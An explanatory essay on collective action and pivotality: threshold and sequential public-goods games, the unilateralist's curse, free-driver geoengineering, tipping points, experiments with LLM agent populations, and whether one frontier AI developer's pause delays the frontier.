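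None of the 183 donors was pivotal. The four groups with less seed money fell short by more than $1,100 each, and the other two raised at least $485 more than they needed. Donors couldn't have known this when they gave, but an adviser with a good forecast could have truthfully told each of them that their gift wouldn't decide whether the centre got its computer.

### Not knowing one's place in the sequence

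In the threshold game, players who know their place in the order can leave contributing to those after them. Andrea Gallice and Ignacio Monzón (2019) showed that hiding people's places can make them contribute even to a linear public good. Suppose four players can each give one unit, which the organiser triples and divides equally among them, so each unit given returns 0.75 to every player. They decide in turn and see only how many of the previous two players gave. Only the first two can work out their place from this.

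In the equilibrium that Gallice and Monzón describe, each player gives unless they see a refusal. A player who sees two gifts is equally likely to be third or fourth. If this player gives, everyone gives and the player gains 2. If the player refuses, they gain 1.5 if they are third, because the fourth player will then refuse too, and 2.25 if they are fourth. Refusing therefore gains 1.875 on average, which is less than the gain from giving.

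A player who knew they were fourth would refuse, because 2.25 is more than 2. The third player would then have nobody to persuade and would also refuse, and the first two would refuse for the same reason.

Anwar and Georgalos tested this game with 96 people, mostly students, at Lancaster University. Groups of four played ten rounds, with new partners each time, and each player could put ten tokens into either the common project or a private account. Players said in advance what they would do for each number of earlier gifts they might see.

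| What players saw | Knew their place? | Gave after seeing only gifts | Average gift, out of 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous two players | No | 82% | 6.8 |
| Previous player | No | 82% | 7.2 |
| Previous two players | Yes | 74% | 5.8 |

Hiding players' places in the order of moves raised giving. When players knew their place and saw only gifts, the rate of giving fell from 84 percent in first place to 60 percent in last. Anwar and Georgalos also report 35 percent for last place, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

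However, Anwar and Georgalos estimate that only about a quarter of players behaved as Gallice and Monzón's model predicts. Most of the others either gave whenever they saw at least one gift or gave regardless of what they saw. The model predicts that players who don't know their place in the order will refuse after seeing one gift and one refusal, but they gave nearly as often then as after seeing two gifts.

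Anwar, Bruno and SenGupta extend the model to people who give in batches, as they might on a crowdfunding site that updates its total once a day. A person can then be pivotal by persuading later batches to give. This influence is greatest when people who see a refusal still give with some intermediate probability. If they always gave or never did, another gift in a batch that already contained a refusal wouldn't change their behaviour.

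### When to go first, wait or pledge on condition

If the main risk is that too few others will join, an adviser should recommend a conditional pledge. For example, if each of the other three neighbours has a 5 percent chance of paying the contractor, a self-interested principal shouldn't pay without a refund. They should pledge if a refund is offered and the organiser is at least 38 percent likely to return the money after a failure. If each neighbour's chance of paying is 90 percent, the principal should keep the money even if the refund is certain. A principal who would be glad to pay their share regardless can pledge in either case.

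Waiting is better if the principal can see what the others have done before deciding, and the principal's own choice won't influence them. Suppose each of the other neighbours has a 50 percent chance of going to move the tree. On average, the principal gets 0.68 by going without waiting, 0.5 by staying in, and 0.8 by waiting and then going only if exactly one more person is needed. An adviser can't recommend waiting to everyone, since all four would then wait for one another. In a fixed sequence like the five-player game, a self-interested principal in an early place should openly refuse, as long as enough reliable players remain.

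Going first makes sense if it will lead enough other people to contribute. It must raise the chance of success by at least 20 percentage points for a self-interested neighbour, or by at least 8 points for one who gives the others' interests half as much weight as their own.

Anwar and Georgalos's results allow a rough estimate of the return from giving in the linear game where players saw only the previous choice. Players gave 82 percent of the time after a gift and 54 percent after a refusal. If those rates held at every later place, a gift from the first player would lead to an average of 0.38 more gifts from the others than a refusal would. The first player would then get back 0.75 × 1.38, or about 1.04 units for each unit given, which is slightly more than the gift, while the last player would get back only 0.75.

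An adviser who knows that a self-interested principal moves last should say so and recommend keeping the money, although this gives up the advantage of hiding players' positions in the order. An organiser who wants that advantage can honestly decline to publish the order, but shouldn't tell the last player that others have yet to move.

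## When one actor can decide alone: the unilateralist's curse

In a sequence of five players with a threshold of three, two could refuse and the group would still succeed. But when any one actor can bring about an outcome for everybody, restraint succeeds only if every actor holds back. If 20 countries could each cool the planet and 19 hold back, the twentieth can still cool it. Restraint is then a threshold game with k = n, in which every actor is a veto player.

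In the earlier games, people withheld contributions mainly out of self-interest. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a case in which nobody is selfish but someone may still act when everyone should hold back. Several actors can each carry out an initiative, and each wants to do so only if it serves the common good. Each estimates the initiative's value separately, with some error. Because one actor is enough to carry it out, whether it happens depends on the most optimistic estimate. The unilateralist's curse is the resulting tendency for such initiatives to happen too often.

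One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have imported them, but in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin brought in a dozen or two, expecting little harm. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

### The most optimistic of many

Let V be the true value of the initiative, and let each actor's estimate be V plus an independent random error with cumulative distribution F. If V is negative, an actor wrongly judges the initiative good with probability p = 1 − F(−V). The chance that at least one of n actors does so is

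1 − (1 − p)^n.

The table uses p = 0.1. If errors are normally distributed, this is the error rate when the harm is about 1.28 times the standard deviation of the estimates.

| Actors | Harmful act happens | All of one actor's peers refrain | Individual error rate that would keep the risk at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 90% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 66% | 2.1% |
| 20 | 88% | 14% | 0.5% |

The actors in the last row are as careful as those in the first. A larger group's average estimate tends to be more accurate, but its highest estimate tends to be further above the truth.

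The third column is the pivot probability. One actor's restraint is decisive only if all its peers refrain, which happens 66 percent of the time with five actors and 14 percent with 20. Acting is decisive with the same probability, because an act changes nothing if somebody else acts too. An actor can guarantee the outcome by acting, but if it refrains, the outcome depends on the others.

An adviser could therefore truthfully tell one of the 20 actors that its restraint will probably change nothing. This is no reason to act if the actor cares only about the common good. Its choice matters only if all the others refrain, so it should choose whatever would be best in that case, however unlikely.

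The probability matters again when acting brings a private gain. Suppose each of 20 actors loses 5 units if anyone acts, but anyone who acts gains 3. By refraining, one actor prevents an expected loss of 0.68 units to itself and 13.5 to the whole group. A selfish principal should therefore act, while one who counts everyone equally should refrain. With only five actors, refraining would save the actor itself 3.3 units on average, so even a selfish principal should refrain.

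### Best shots and weakest links

One act is also enough in the volunteer's dilemma, but there the act is beneficial and the danger is that nobody will do it. In a large group somebody will probably act on a whim, as in Goeree and colleagues' model of volunteering. This helps when the act is clearing a lane but is harmful when the act is publishing the recipe for a dangerous virus.

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes public goods by how individual contributions combine. The group gets the largest single contribution to a best-shot good, as in the volunteer's dilemma, and the smallest contribution to a weakest-link good, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Restraint is a weakest-link good when any member could carry out the act alone, because the least restrained member determines whether it happens.

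Hirshleifer found that underprovision was much milder for weakest-link goods, and worse for best-shot goods, than for goods whose contributions add up. The result for weakest-link goods makes sense because the smallest contribution determines how much is provided, so nobody can free-ride by leaving their own part to others. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same ordering in experiments where players moved in sequence.

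Universal restraint should therefore be fairly easy to sustain when everyone knows it is worth having. The unilateralist's curse arises because the actors disagree about whether it is. If each of 20 actors has a 10 percent chance of concluding that they should abandon restraint, at least one of them is likely to do so.

### The free driver

Actors may also disagree because they want different things. Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, cites a rough cost of $8 billion a year, which a country with a medium-sized economy could pay alone. He assumes that other countries can't easily undo the cooling, so the country that wants the most cooling sets the level for all, and the others get more than they want. Weitzman calls that country a free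 driver, in contrast to a free rider, which provides too little of something that everyone wants.

Suppose five countries with equal populations want 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1 degree of cooling. Weitzman somewhat arbitrarily proposes treating excess cooling as three times as bad as an equal shortfall, so suppose a country loses 0.75 for each degree too much and 0.25 for each degree too little. The free driver chooses 1 degree, and the five countries' losses total 2.1. With no cooling they would lose only 0.55, and at the best level, 0.2 degrees, they would lose 0.50.

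Weitzman shows that a vote can find the best level. With these weights, raising the level should require three-quarters of the votes, and lowering it should require only one-quarter. Four of the five countries would approve a rise from 0 to 0.2 degrees, but only three would approve a further rise to 0.4. The result depends on all countries weighing excess and shortfall in the same way. Weitzman calls his proposal naive because countries have seldom accepted binding international votes.

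*Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues, 2020) reports a laboratory test of free driving that did not mention the climate. Each of six two-person teams could pay for up to 15 units of a common quantity. Two teams did best if the total was 2, two if it was 6 and two if it was 10. A total of 6 would have been best for the group, but the average was 9.8. The two teams that wanted 10 supplied 86 percent of the total. Earnings were 82 percent of the maximum.

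In other groups, teams could also pay to reduce the total. The average total fell to 5.97, almost exactly the best level, but earnings fell to 34 percent of the maximum. Teams spent money cancelling one another's efforts, and the total varied widely. It was exactly 6 in only 4.4 percent of rounds, and at or below zero in about 23 percent.

The ability to act alone can also influence others before anyone uses it. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) suggests that a credible threat by one vulnerable country to deploy alone may lead others to organise a joint deployment first.

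### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for people who act for the common good. Under this principle, anyone who could carry out or block an initiative alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough that the group has no bias either way.

They describe three ways to follow it. The first is to pool information before anyone decides. This may settle the disagreement, but people who share all their evidence can still disagree, and sharing may be dangerous if the question is whether to publish a secret. The second is for each actor to adjust its estimate of the initiative's value by assuming that all the others have decided against it. The third is for each actor to keep its own opinion but leave the decision to the group, an institution or one chosen member.

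The following example compares these methods. An initiative is equally likely to bring the group a gain of 1 or a loss of 1. Each of five actors independently has a 90 percent chance of judging correctly which it will be.

| Rule | Good initiative happens | Harmful one happens | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own judgement | almost 100% | 41% | 0.30 |
| Each acts on half of its favourable judgements | 95% | 23% | 0.36 |
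| One chosen actor decides | 90% | 10% | 0.40 |
| The majority decides | 99% | 1% | 0.49 |

The best possible average is 0.50. Pooling information would do as well as the majority vote here, because all five judgements are equally reliable.

The second rule comes from reasoning as if one's choice were decisive. An actor that judges the initiative good has a 90 percent chance of being right. But if the other four follow their own judgements, its act changes the outcome only when all four have judged the initiative harmful. Four judgements against one make the odds 729 to 1 that it is harmful, so the actor should refrain.

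But if all five reason this way, nobody ever acts, and the others' restraint is no longer evidence of what they think. If the actors can't communicate, they do best when each acts on about half of its favourable judgements. With 20 actors, that falls to about 13 percent.

In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, estimates also vary in strength, so actors can set a minimum estimate for going ahead instead of acting at random. If true values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution, an actor should go ahead only when its estimate exceeds 0.54 with two actors, or 1 with four. An actor deciding alone would take an estimate of 0.54 to mean a true value of about 0.27, since half the variation in estimates is error. With two actors, the decision matters only if the other declines, and in that case the same estimate implies an expected true value of about zero.

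People seem to be bad at this kind of reasoning. In *Cursed Beliefs with Common-Value Public Goods* (Cox, 2014), groups of five decided whether to pay for a good of uncertain value, and each player had some private information about that value. In one game, the payers got the good only if at least four people paid, so getting it suggested that the others' information was favourable. In another, they got it only if no more than two paid, so getting it suggested that the others' information was unfavourable. Players should have paid much more readily in the first game, but they behaved much the same in both. Cox concludes that they failed to consider what getting the good would imply about its value, though this mistake doesn't fully explain how often they paid.

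A 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman gives similar evidence. Buyers bid for an item whose value only the seller knew, so the seller's acceptance was a clue to that value. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reports that the average bid was 3.78 in one version, where buyers who used the clue correctly would have bid about 3, and 0.74 in another, where they would have bid about 1. Ignoring the clue leads to overbidding in the first version and underbidding in the second.

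Each actor has less to reason about when it leaves the decision to others. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its risks, and the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975. When a real vote is impossible, Bostrom and colleagues suggest imagining one and acting only if the majority would approve. This works only if the actor knows something about the others' views. In the example, an actor who knew only its own favourable judgement would expect the majority to agree 90 percent of the time, so it would nearly always go ahead.

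### Inaction and dissent

The principle sometimes favours action. If each of 20 countries must ratify a good treaty and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty fails 88 percent of the time. Under the principle, each country should then be slower to refuse. Bostrom and colleagues give vetoes in the UN Security Council as a real case, though some of those vetoes reflect national interests rather than mistakes about the common good.

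The principle does favour inaction when any one actor can go ahead, so it seems to imply that some admired dissenters acted wrongly. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam, though most of the others with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. The LessWrong post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds the examples of Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, and argues that punishment, loyalty and the habit of deference already hold dissenters back. The blog post *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) similarly suggests that people may already conform about as much as the principle requires, so deliberately following it would make them conform too much.

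The five-actor example shows how that could happen. If fear of punishment already stops people from acting on four out of five favourable judgements, a good initiative happens only 63 percent of the time. The average value is then 0.27, less than if everyone followed their own judgement, and more conformity would lower it further.

Bostrom and colleagues accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past, though they suspect that people remember the successes better. They argue that the curse can exist even where pressures against acting alone outweigh it. They also think those pressures have weakened in science, which now rewards being first. A list of heroes can't settle whether they are right, because it leaves out failures like Austin's.

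Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such dangers. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI falls into all three categories.

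### Who counts as the group

The result of a majority vote also depends on who votes. Bostrom and colleagues consider polling everyone able to carry out the initiative, since these actors are often easy to identify, but they see several problems. For example, two of three such actors might approve something that almost all of the millions of people it affects oppose.

Actors may be capable of acting because they were optimistic about the outcome. Suppose 20 countries consider a technology, and 16 judge it harmful and never develop it. If three of the other four are in favour, a vote among the four capable countries passes by three to one, although 17 of the 20 are opposed. It is also unclear whether a country should have a vote if it intends to go ahead whatever the result.

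A wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. But if people can choose the electorate after seeing who agrees with them, the principle restrains nobody.

### Advice for the most optimistic actor

In the five-actor example, an adviser whose principal is the only one in favour should ask why the other four are holding back, because the odds depend heavily on the answer.

| Reason the other four refrain | Chance that the initiative is good |
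|---|---|
| Each independently judged it harmful | 0.1% |
| All four copied one person who judged it harmful | 50% |
| A rule forbids it, whatever they think | 90% |

In the first case, the principal would need evidence stronger than 6,561 to 1 to outweigh the others. A principal who believes they have such evidence should show it to their peers if that is safe. If the peers understand it and still disagree, the principal has further reason for doubt.

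A commenter on the LessWrong post says that a majority who all follow one guru shouldn't count as many separate opinions, and the second row reflects this. Another commenter notes that most of those who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. Their silence was therefore weak evidence about the common good.

In the third case, the others' restraint gives no information about the initiative. But if the rule leaves the decision to a majority vote, breaking the rule gives up the most reliable method in the example. The adviser should normally recommend asking for a vote.

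The number of peers also matters. Thaler (1988) quotes a remark about land auctions that a bidder who beats two or three rivals may feel fine, but one who beats 50 should feel ill. The only actor to favour an initiative that 50 informed peers have rejected is in a similar position. If the initiative is irreversible and will still be possible next year, waiting for more evidence is usually better than acting now.

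The adviser can still share a favourable estimate. The commenter who gave the guru example recommends, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." A group that pools its information needs the optimist's honest opinion as much as anyone else's.

A free driver needs different advice, because it may be right in thinking that it would benefit from acting. If the principal is a country that cares only about itself, the honest recommendation may be to go ahead. The adviser should still report the harm to other countries and the risk that they will retaliate. If they can counteract the cooling, the principal could pay for the cooling and end up with a climate that suits nobody.

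## Critical mass and the spread of restraint

A country that refrains from cooling the planet may lead others to refrain too. One actor's choice can have a small direct effect and a much larger effect through others who follow it. An adviser who reports only the direct effect then leaves out most of what the choice would change. But it is easy to overestimate how many will follow, and in a commons other users may respond to one user's restraint by taking more.

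### The person who isn't there

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. He imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One has a threshold of 0, one a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, which brings in the second. Those two bring in the third, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody joins in because everyone else would need to see at least two people rioting.

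The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, so average willingness doesn't show which person mattered. A crowd in which everyone's threshold is 1 is far more willing on average, yet nobody acts because each person waits for someone else to start. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the exact condition for all N people to join: for every number L from 0 to N − 1, more than L people must have thresholds of L or less.

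Suppose the 100 people are households deciding whether to stop watering their gardens in a drought, with Granovetter's original thresholds. If the household with a threshold of 1 refuses to stop whatever the others do, only one household stops instead of 100. If the household with a threshold of 60 refuses, 60 stop. The first refusal therefore reduces the number of households that stop by 99, and the second reduces it by 40. These differences add up to 5,050 over all the households. The total exceeds 100 because, as with Parfit's miners, several people can each be necessary to the same result.

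An adviser will rarely know everyone's threshold. If each of 100 households has a threshold drawn at random from 0 to 99, Granovetter's calculation shows that about half of such groups end with one participant or none. Calculating the rest of the distribution gives an average of 12 participants and only a 2.7 percent chance that all 100 join. One more household that stops watering regardless of what the others do would bring in another 12 on average, but more than a third of the time it would bring in nobody.

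### Stable and unstable points

The economist Thomas Schelling studied such processes with a diagram. The horizontal axis shows how many people are taking part, and a rising curve shows how many would be willing to at that number. A diagonal line marks where the two are equal. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Schelling drew a smooth curve and found that it can meet the diagonal at several points, each of which is an equilibrium.

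Suppose the 100 households' thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 10. Their cumulative curve crosses the diagonal at about 1, 14 and 100. At 1 and 100 it passes from above the diagonal to below it, so these points are stable. If a few households take part instead of 1, for example, some drop out because too few others are taking part. At 14 the curve passes from below to above, so that point is unstable. It is the critical mass, because participation falls to 1 if it starts at 13 and grows to 100 if it starts at 15.

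It doesn't take 14 committed households to get there, however, because committed households attract followers on the way.

| Households that restrain whatever the others do | Final number restraining | Added by the last committed household |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | |
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 100 | 94.5 |

The first three seem to achieve little, but the fourth would achieve just as little without them. Granovetter kept the average at 25 and increased the standard deviation. The final number rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

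Macy and Evtushenko simulated groups at this critical spread and let people occasionally act against their thresholds, with an average error rate of 3 percent. Without errors, participation spread to nearly everyone in a quarter of the groups of 100 and failed to spread in the rest. With errors, it reached everyone in every one of these groups within 25 steps, because somebody eventually filled each gap by accident. Groups of ten remained hard to predict. This suggests that any one person has limited influence in a large and willing group, since somebody else will probably start if that person holds back.

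### Whether early or late contributions add more

How others respond also depends on how much each contribution adds to the good. In 1985, the sociologists Pamela Oliver, Gerald Marwell and Ruy Teixeira distinguished accelerating goods, for which early contributions add little and later ones add much, from decelerating goods, for which the reverse is true. Suppose ten people can each give up 0.10 to contribute, and all ten contributions together are worth 1 to each person.

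| Contribution | Benefit it adds for each person, accelerating | Benefit it adds for each person, decelerating |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 5th | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 6th | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 10th | 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19 | 0.01 |

With the accelerating good, no self-interested person would make any of the first five contributions for its direct effect. If five committed people make them, each of the other five gains by contributing too. Oliver and her colleagues concluded that start-up costs are the main obstacle to providing such goods and that agreements are especially useful for overcoming them.

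With the decelerating good, self-interested people make five contributions and stop. If one committed person contributes first, the others make only four. The total is still five, so the committed person has only saved somebody else 0.10.

### Overturning a convention

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a committed minority can change what a whole group does. In the experiment, 194 people played in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, players met in random pairs and each typed a name for the same pictured face. Each player gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates of the experimenters began insisting on a different one.

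In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 percent, an average of 6 percent of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five where they made up 25 to 31 percent, adoption ranged from 72 to 100 percent. In one trial, the failed and successful minorities differed in size by only one person, but they were in different groups, so chance may also have played a part.

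A player gains by switching only if more than half of their partners use the new name. A quarter can be enough because players judge from a short memory. In the model that Centola and colleagues fitted, players use whichever name they heard more often in their last 12 interactions. Let C be the committed share, x the share of everyone using the new name, and q(x) the chance that the new name has the majority in 12 random encounters, with ties settled by a coin toss. In a steady state,

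x = C + (1 − C) × q(x).

When C is 24 percent, x can settle at about 30 percent, with only 7 percent of the uncommitted players using the new name at any time. Above 24.2 percent, that low solution disappears, and in the only remaining solution everyone uses the new name. The simulations by Centola and colleagues tip at the same point.

They stress that the 25 percent figure is not universal. In their simulations, a minority of less than 10 percent was enough when the new convention paid twice as much as the old one. The confederates also had no reason to give up, whereas a real player who used the new name when a quarter of the group did would lose 5 cents per round on average, and one who kept the old name would gain 5 cents. Centola told Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution* that a minority of 24 percent sees little effect and may become discouraged, because its members can't tell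 how close they are to the threshold.

### Staying with a harmful norm

Groups can also keep a convention that most members would be better off without. Suppose a new practice is worth 1 more to each person than the old one, but each mismatch with a partner costs both people d. If a share x of the others have switched, switching pays when

x > (d − 1)/(2d).

A person should switch once a quarter of the others have if d is 2, or once 45 percent have if d is 10. If d is 1 or less, there is no trap, because a person gains by switching as soon as anyone else has.

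In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) studied groups whose members' preferences gradually moved away from an established norm. A threshold model correctly predicted whether the norm would change in 96 percent of the groups. When players could choose the penalty for not conforming, they set it too high, and harmful norms persisted. The people who started change tended to tolerate risk more and dislike conformity more. Policies that gave people a common understanding of the benefits of change helped them abandon harmful norms.

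This suggests that an adviser may do more good by lowering the penalty for early movers than by urging one principal to move first. It also shows that 96 percent accuracy is possible when the experimenter controls the payoffs, but nobody controls them in a town or an industry.

### Populations of language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar naming game with AI agents in place of people. In each population, 24 copies of a language model met in random pairs and chose a letter from a list of ten. An agent's score rose if the letters matched and fell if they didn't, and each agent saw only its own last five interactions. Populations of all four models tested settled on a single letter, three of them by the 15th round. Populations of 200 also settled on a single letter.

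Some letters became the convention more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no initial preference. A large enough committed minority could then overturn the convention, but it had to be larger if the population tended to favour the established letter. A critical mass measured for one convention may therefore be wrong for another, even in the same population.

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, also tested games in which individual and group interests conflict, unlike agreeing on a letter, which serves everyone. Ten copies of a small open-weight model, Qwen 2.5, played 20 rounds, and each could contribute up to 20 tokens per round. By default, each agent saw only its own history and the group's overall result. The experimenters then added links that let agents see others' past choices, up to the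 full 90 links needed for every agent to see every other agent's choices.

In a linear public-goods game, each contributed token returned 0.5 to its giver and 5 to the group. Group earnings, with later rounds counting for less, were 9,299 with no links between agents and 5,514 with all 90 links. Under the game's payoff rule, those totals correspond to giving about 66 and 29 percent of the tokens. Agents who could see one another mostly copied low contributions.

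In a threshold version, a project paid nothing until the group had given 800 tokens in total, and then paid 400 per round.

| Links | Group earnings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,628 |
| 40 | 3,057 |
| 70 | about 3,570 |
| 90 | 2,793 |

With full visibility, the group earned little more than the 2,566 it would have earned if nobody had ever given anything. If all ten had given everything for four rounds and then stopped, it would have earned about 5,500. Ilami and Heydari attribute the dip and recovery to two opposing effects: seeing others can spread free riding, but it can also help a group pass the threshold. With 12 runs per condition, the recovery could be partly noise. All the results come from one small model, so they are weak evidence about people or more capable systems. They do show that imitation can spread whatever is common, including a lack of restraint.

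### When others take what one user leaves

A player who ignores the new name loses money once most of the group has adopted it, but in a commons, a player who doesn't follow the others may gain. Suppose ten boats share a fishing ground, and each tonne earns 110 minus the total catch in tonnes. In equilibrium, every boat catches 10 tonnes and earns 100. Some boats then commit to catching 9 tonnes each, and the others choose whatever catch earns them the most.

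| Boats that catch 9 tonnes | Extra catch by the others | Fall in total catch | Earnings of a restrained boat | Earnings of each other boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90.9 | 102.0 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 97.5 | 117.4 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 130.5 | 210.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 180.0 | |

When one boat leaves a tonne in the sea, the other nine catch nine-tenths of it. With n boats, the total catch falls by 1/n of a tonne, which is one kilogram if there are 1,000 boats. "Your restraint changes almost nothing" is therefore true of the total as well here, unlike in the linear fund, where each gift added three units.

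If all ten boats restrain themselves, the catch falls by the full 10 tonnes, and every boat earns 80 more than before. Restraint is therefore an accelerating good, but it lacks the self-interested followers who made contributions spread in the earlier example. Joining lowers a boat's own earnings, and the loss grows as more boats restrain themselves, from 9 for the first boat to 30 for the tenth.

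The size of the offset depends on the commons. When one household saves water, its neighbours don't usually water their gardens more unless the town relaxes its restrictions in response. If a fishing authority fixes the total catch and lets other boats use any unused quota, the offset is complete, but there is none if a boat can retire its quota. Rival AI companies could respond to one company's pause by pausing too or by taking its customers.

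Let f be the amount that followers save for each unit the principal saves, and r the share of all those savings that other users take. The net saving per unit is

(1 + f) × (1 − r).

Imitation makes up for the offset when f exceeds r/(1 − r). If others take half of the savings (r = 0.5), the principal needs followers who together save at least as much as the principal does. If others take nine-tenths (r = 0.9), the followers must save nine times as much. If others take everything (r = 1), imitation achieves nothing until it reaches the users who would otherwise take the savings.

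Others are most likely to follow when restraint is visible and brings them something besides the shared good, such as approval, access to customers who demand it, or a cheaper way of doing without. In the fishing example, if buyers paid restrained boats a premium of more than 30, restraint would be worthwhile for every boat, including the tenth.

### What an adviser can say about influence

It is true but misleading to tell a household with unknown neighbours that its restraint might start a cascade, unless the adviser also gives a probability. If thresholds are drawn at random, an honest adviser would say that the household can expect about 12 followers on average but may well get none, and that the average depends on a few large cascades. Without evidence about the thresholds, even the figure of 12 is a guess.

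A selfish principal can need a very large number of followers to justify giving. In the 1,000-player fund, where each gift returned 0.003 to each player, one gift would have to prompt 333 others to pay for itself. By contrast, the first player's gift in Anwar and Georgalos's four-player experiment led to roughly 0.38 more gifts from the others. A principal who gave strangers' gains half the weight of their own had reason to give to the fund even if nobody followed, so the adviser has no need to exaggerate how many would.

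Two neighbours who stop watering in the same week may both have read the same notice, so the order in which they stopped is poor evidence that one influenced the other. A better test is to tell a random selection of households what the first household did and compare their water use with that of the rest. The adviser should also check whether other users took more water, and whether somebody else would have gone first anyway. A survey of thresholds can help if it reports how many people would act after one, two or three others had, since an average does not show the gaps where a cascade stops.

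Slow progress is a poor indicator of how close a minority is to success. In the naming model, a committed minority of 15 percent wins over almost nobody, and one of 24 percent wins over about 7 percent of the rest. In a group of 24 people, the difference is about one convert. An adviser to a struggling minority therefore shouldn't present the lack of converts as proof of failure, or claim that success is near.

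An adviser can sometimes truthfully describe a larger effect when advising several people together than when advising any one of them. In the example with four committed households, one household acting alone would attract almost nobody else. If the adviser knows the thresholds and all four are willing to commit, the adviser can accurately tell them that together they would bring in everyone else.

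## Is a single frontier AI developer's restraint decisive?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. There are about as many of them as there were committed households in the town that stopped watering, which can make each one seem pivotal. The argument is that only a few companies can push the frontier forward, that the others in such a small group will notice if one holds back, and that its restraint therefore changes the outcome.

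The middle step fits Olson's intermediate group, whose members notice when one of them withholds its contribution. But rivals can notice a pause and carry on as before. Whether a pause is decisive also depends on the outcome in question: the date when any company reaches a given level of capability, the rivals' own decisions about slowing down, or the survival of an agreement that needs the company's signature. A company can decide one of these without affecting the others.

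### How many developers there are

On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Nvidia mainly sells chips, so five of the signatories compete to train leading models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) counts only four companies in the top group.

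China adds more developers. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability, and every model at the top of that index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. A developer seven months behind can undo a pause that lasts a year, but not one of a few weeks. So the premise that there are few developers is true for short pauses and weaker for longer ones.

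### How much a lone pause delays the frontier

Suppose companies A, B and C would reach a given level of capability in weeks 0, 7 and 16, and that pausing would delay any of them by 26 weeks.

| Companies that pause | Week when the level is first reached |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| B, C or both | 0 |
| A | 7 |
| A and B | 16 |
| A, B and C | 26 |

If A pauses alone, the level arrives seven weeks late, because B gets there first. A lone pause by B or C delays nothing. But B's pause adds nine weeks once A has paused, and C's adds ten once A and B have both paused. A lone pause therefore delays the frontier only if the leading company makes it, and by no more than the gap to the next developer. A six-week pause by A would delay it by six weeks, but extending that pause to a year would add only one more week.

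This assumes that B keeps to its schedule. B might speed up if it won A's customers, or slow down if it had been learning from A's models.

The gap at the top is usually small. The Decoder reports that Epoch AI researcher Jaeho Lee found that the lead on the index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for about a year, and no later model has led for much more than three months. These figures are only a rough guide to the gap between companies, since a company can overtake its own model, and a new leader may have passed the old one's level before it was released. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the gap higher. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

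Developers behind the frontier limit what a joint pause by the leaders could achieve. Some of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

| Followers | Lag behind the leading models | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, general capability | 4 months on average | From January 2026 |
| Open-weight models, cyber capability | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
| Chinese models, general capability | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Since 2023 |

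The four-month figure comes from an Epoch AI analysis published in May, and the newer cyber figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The two measure different skills, so comparing them doesn't show that open-weight models have fallen further behind.

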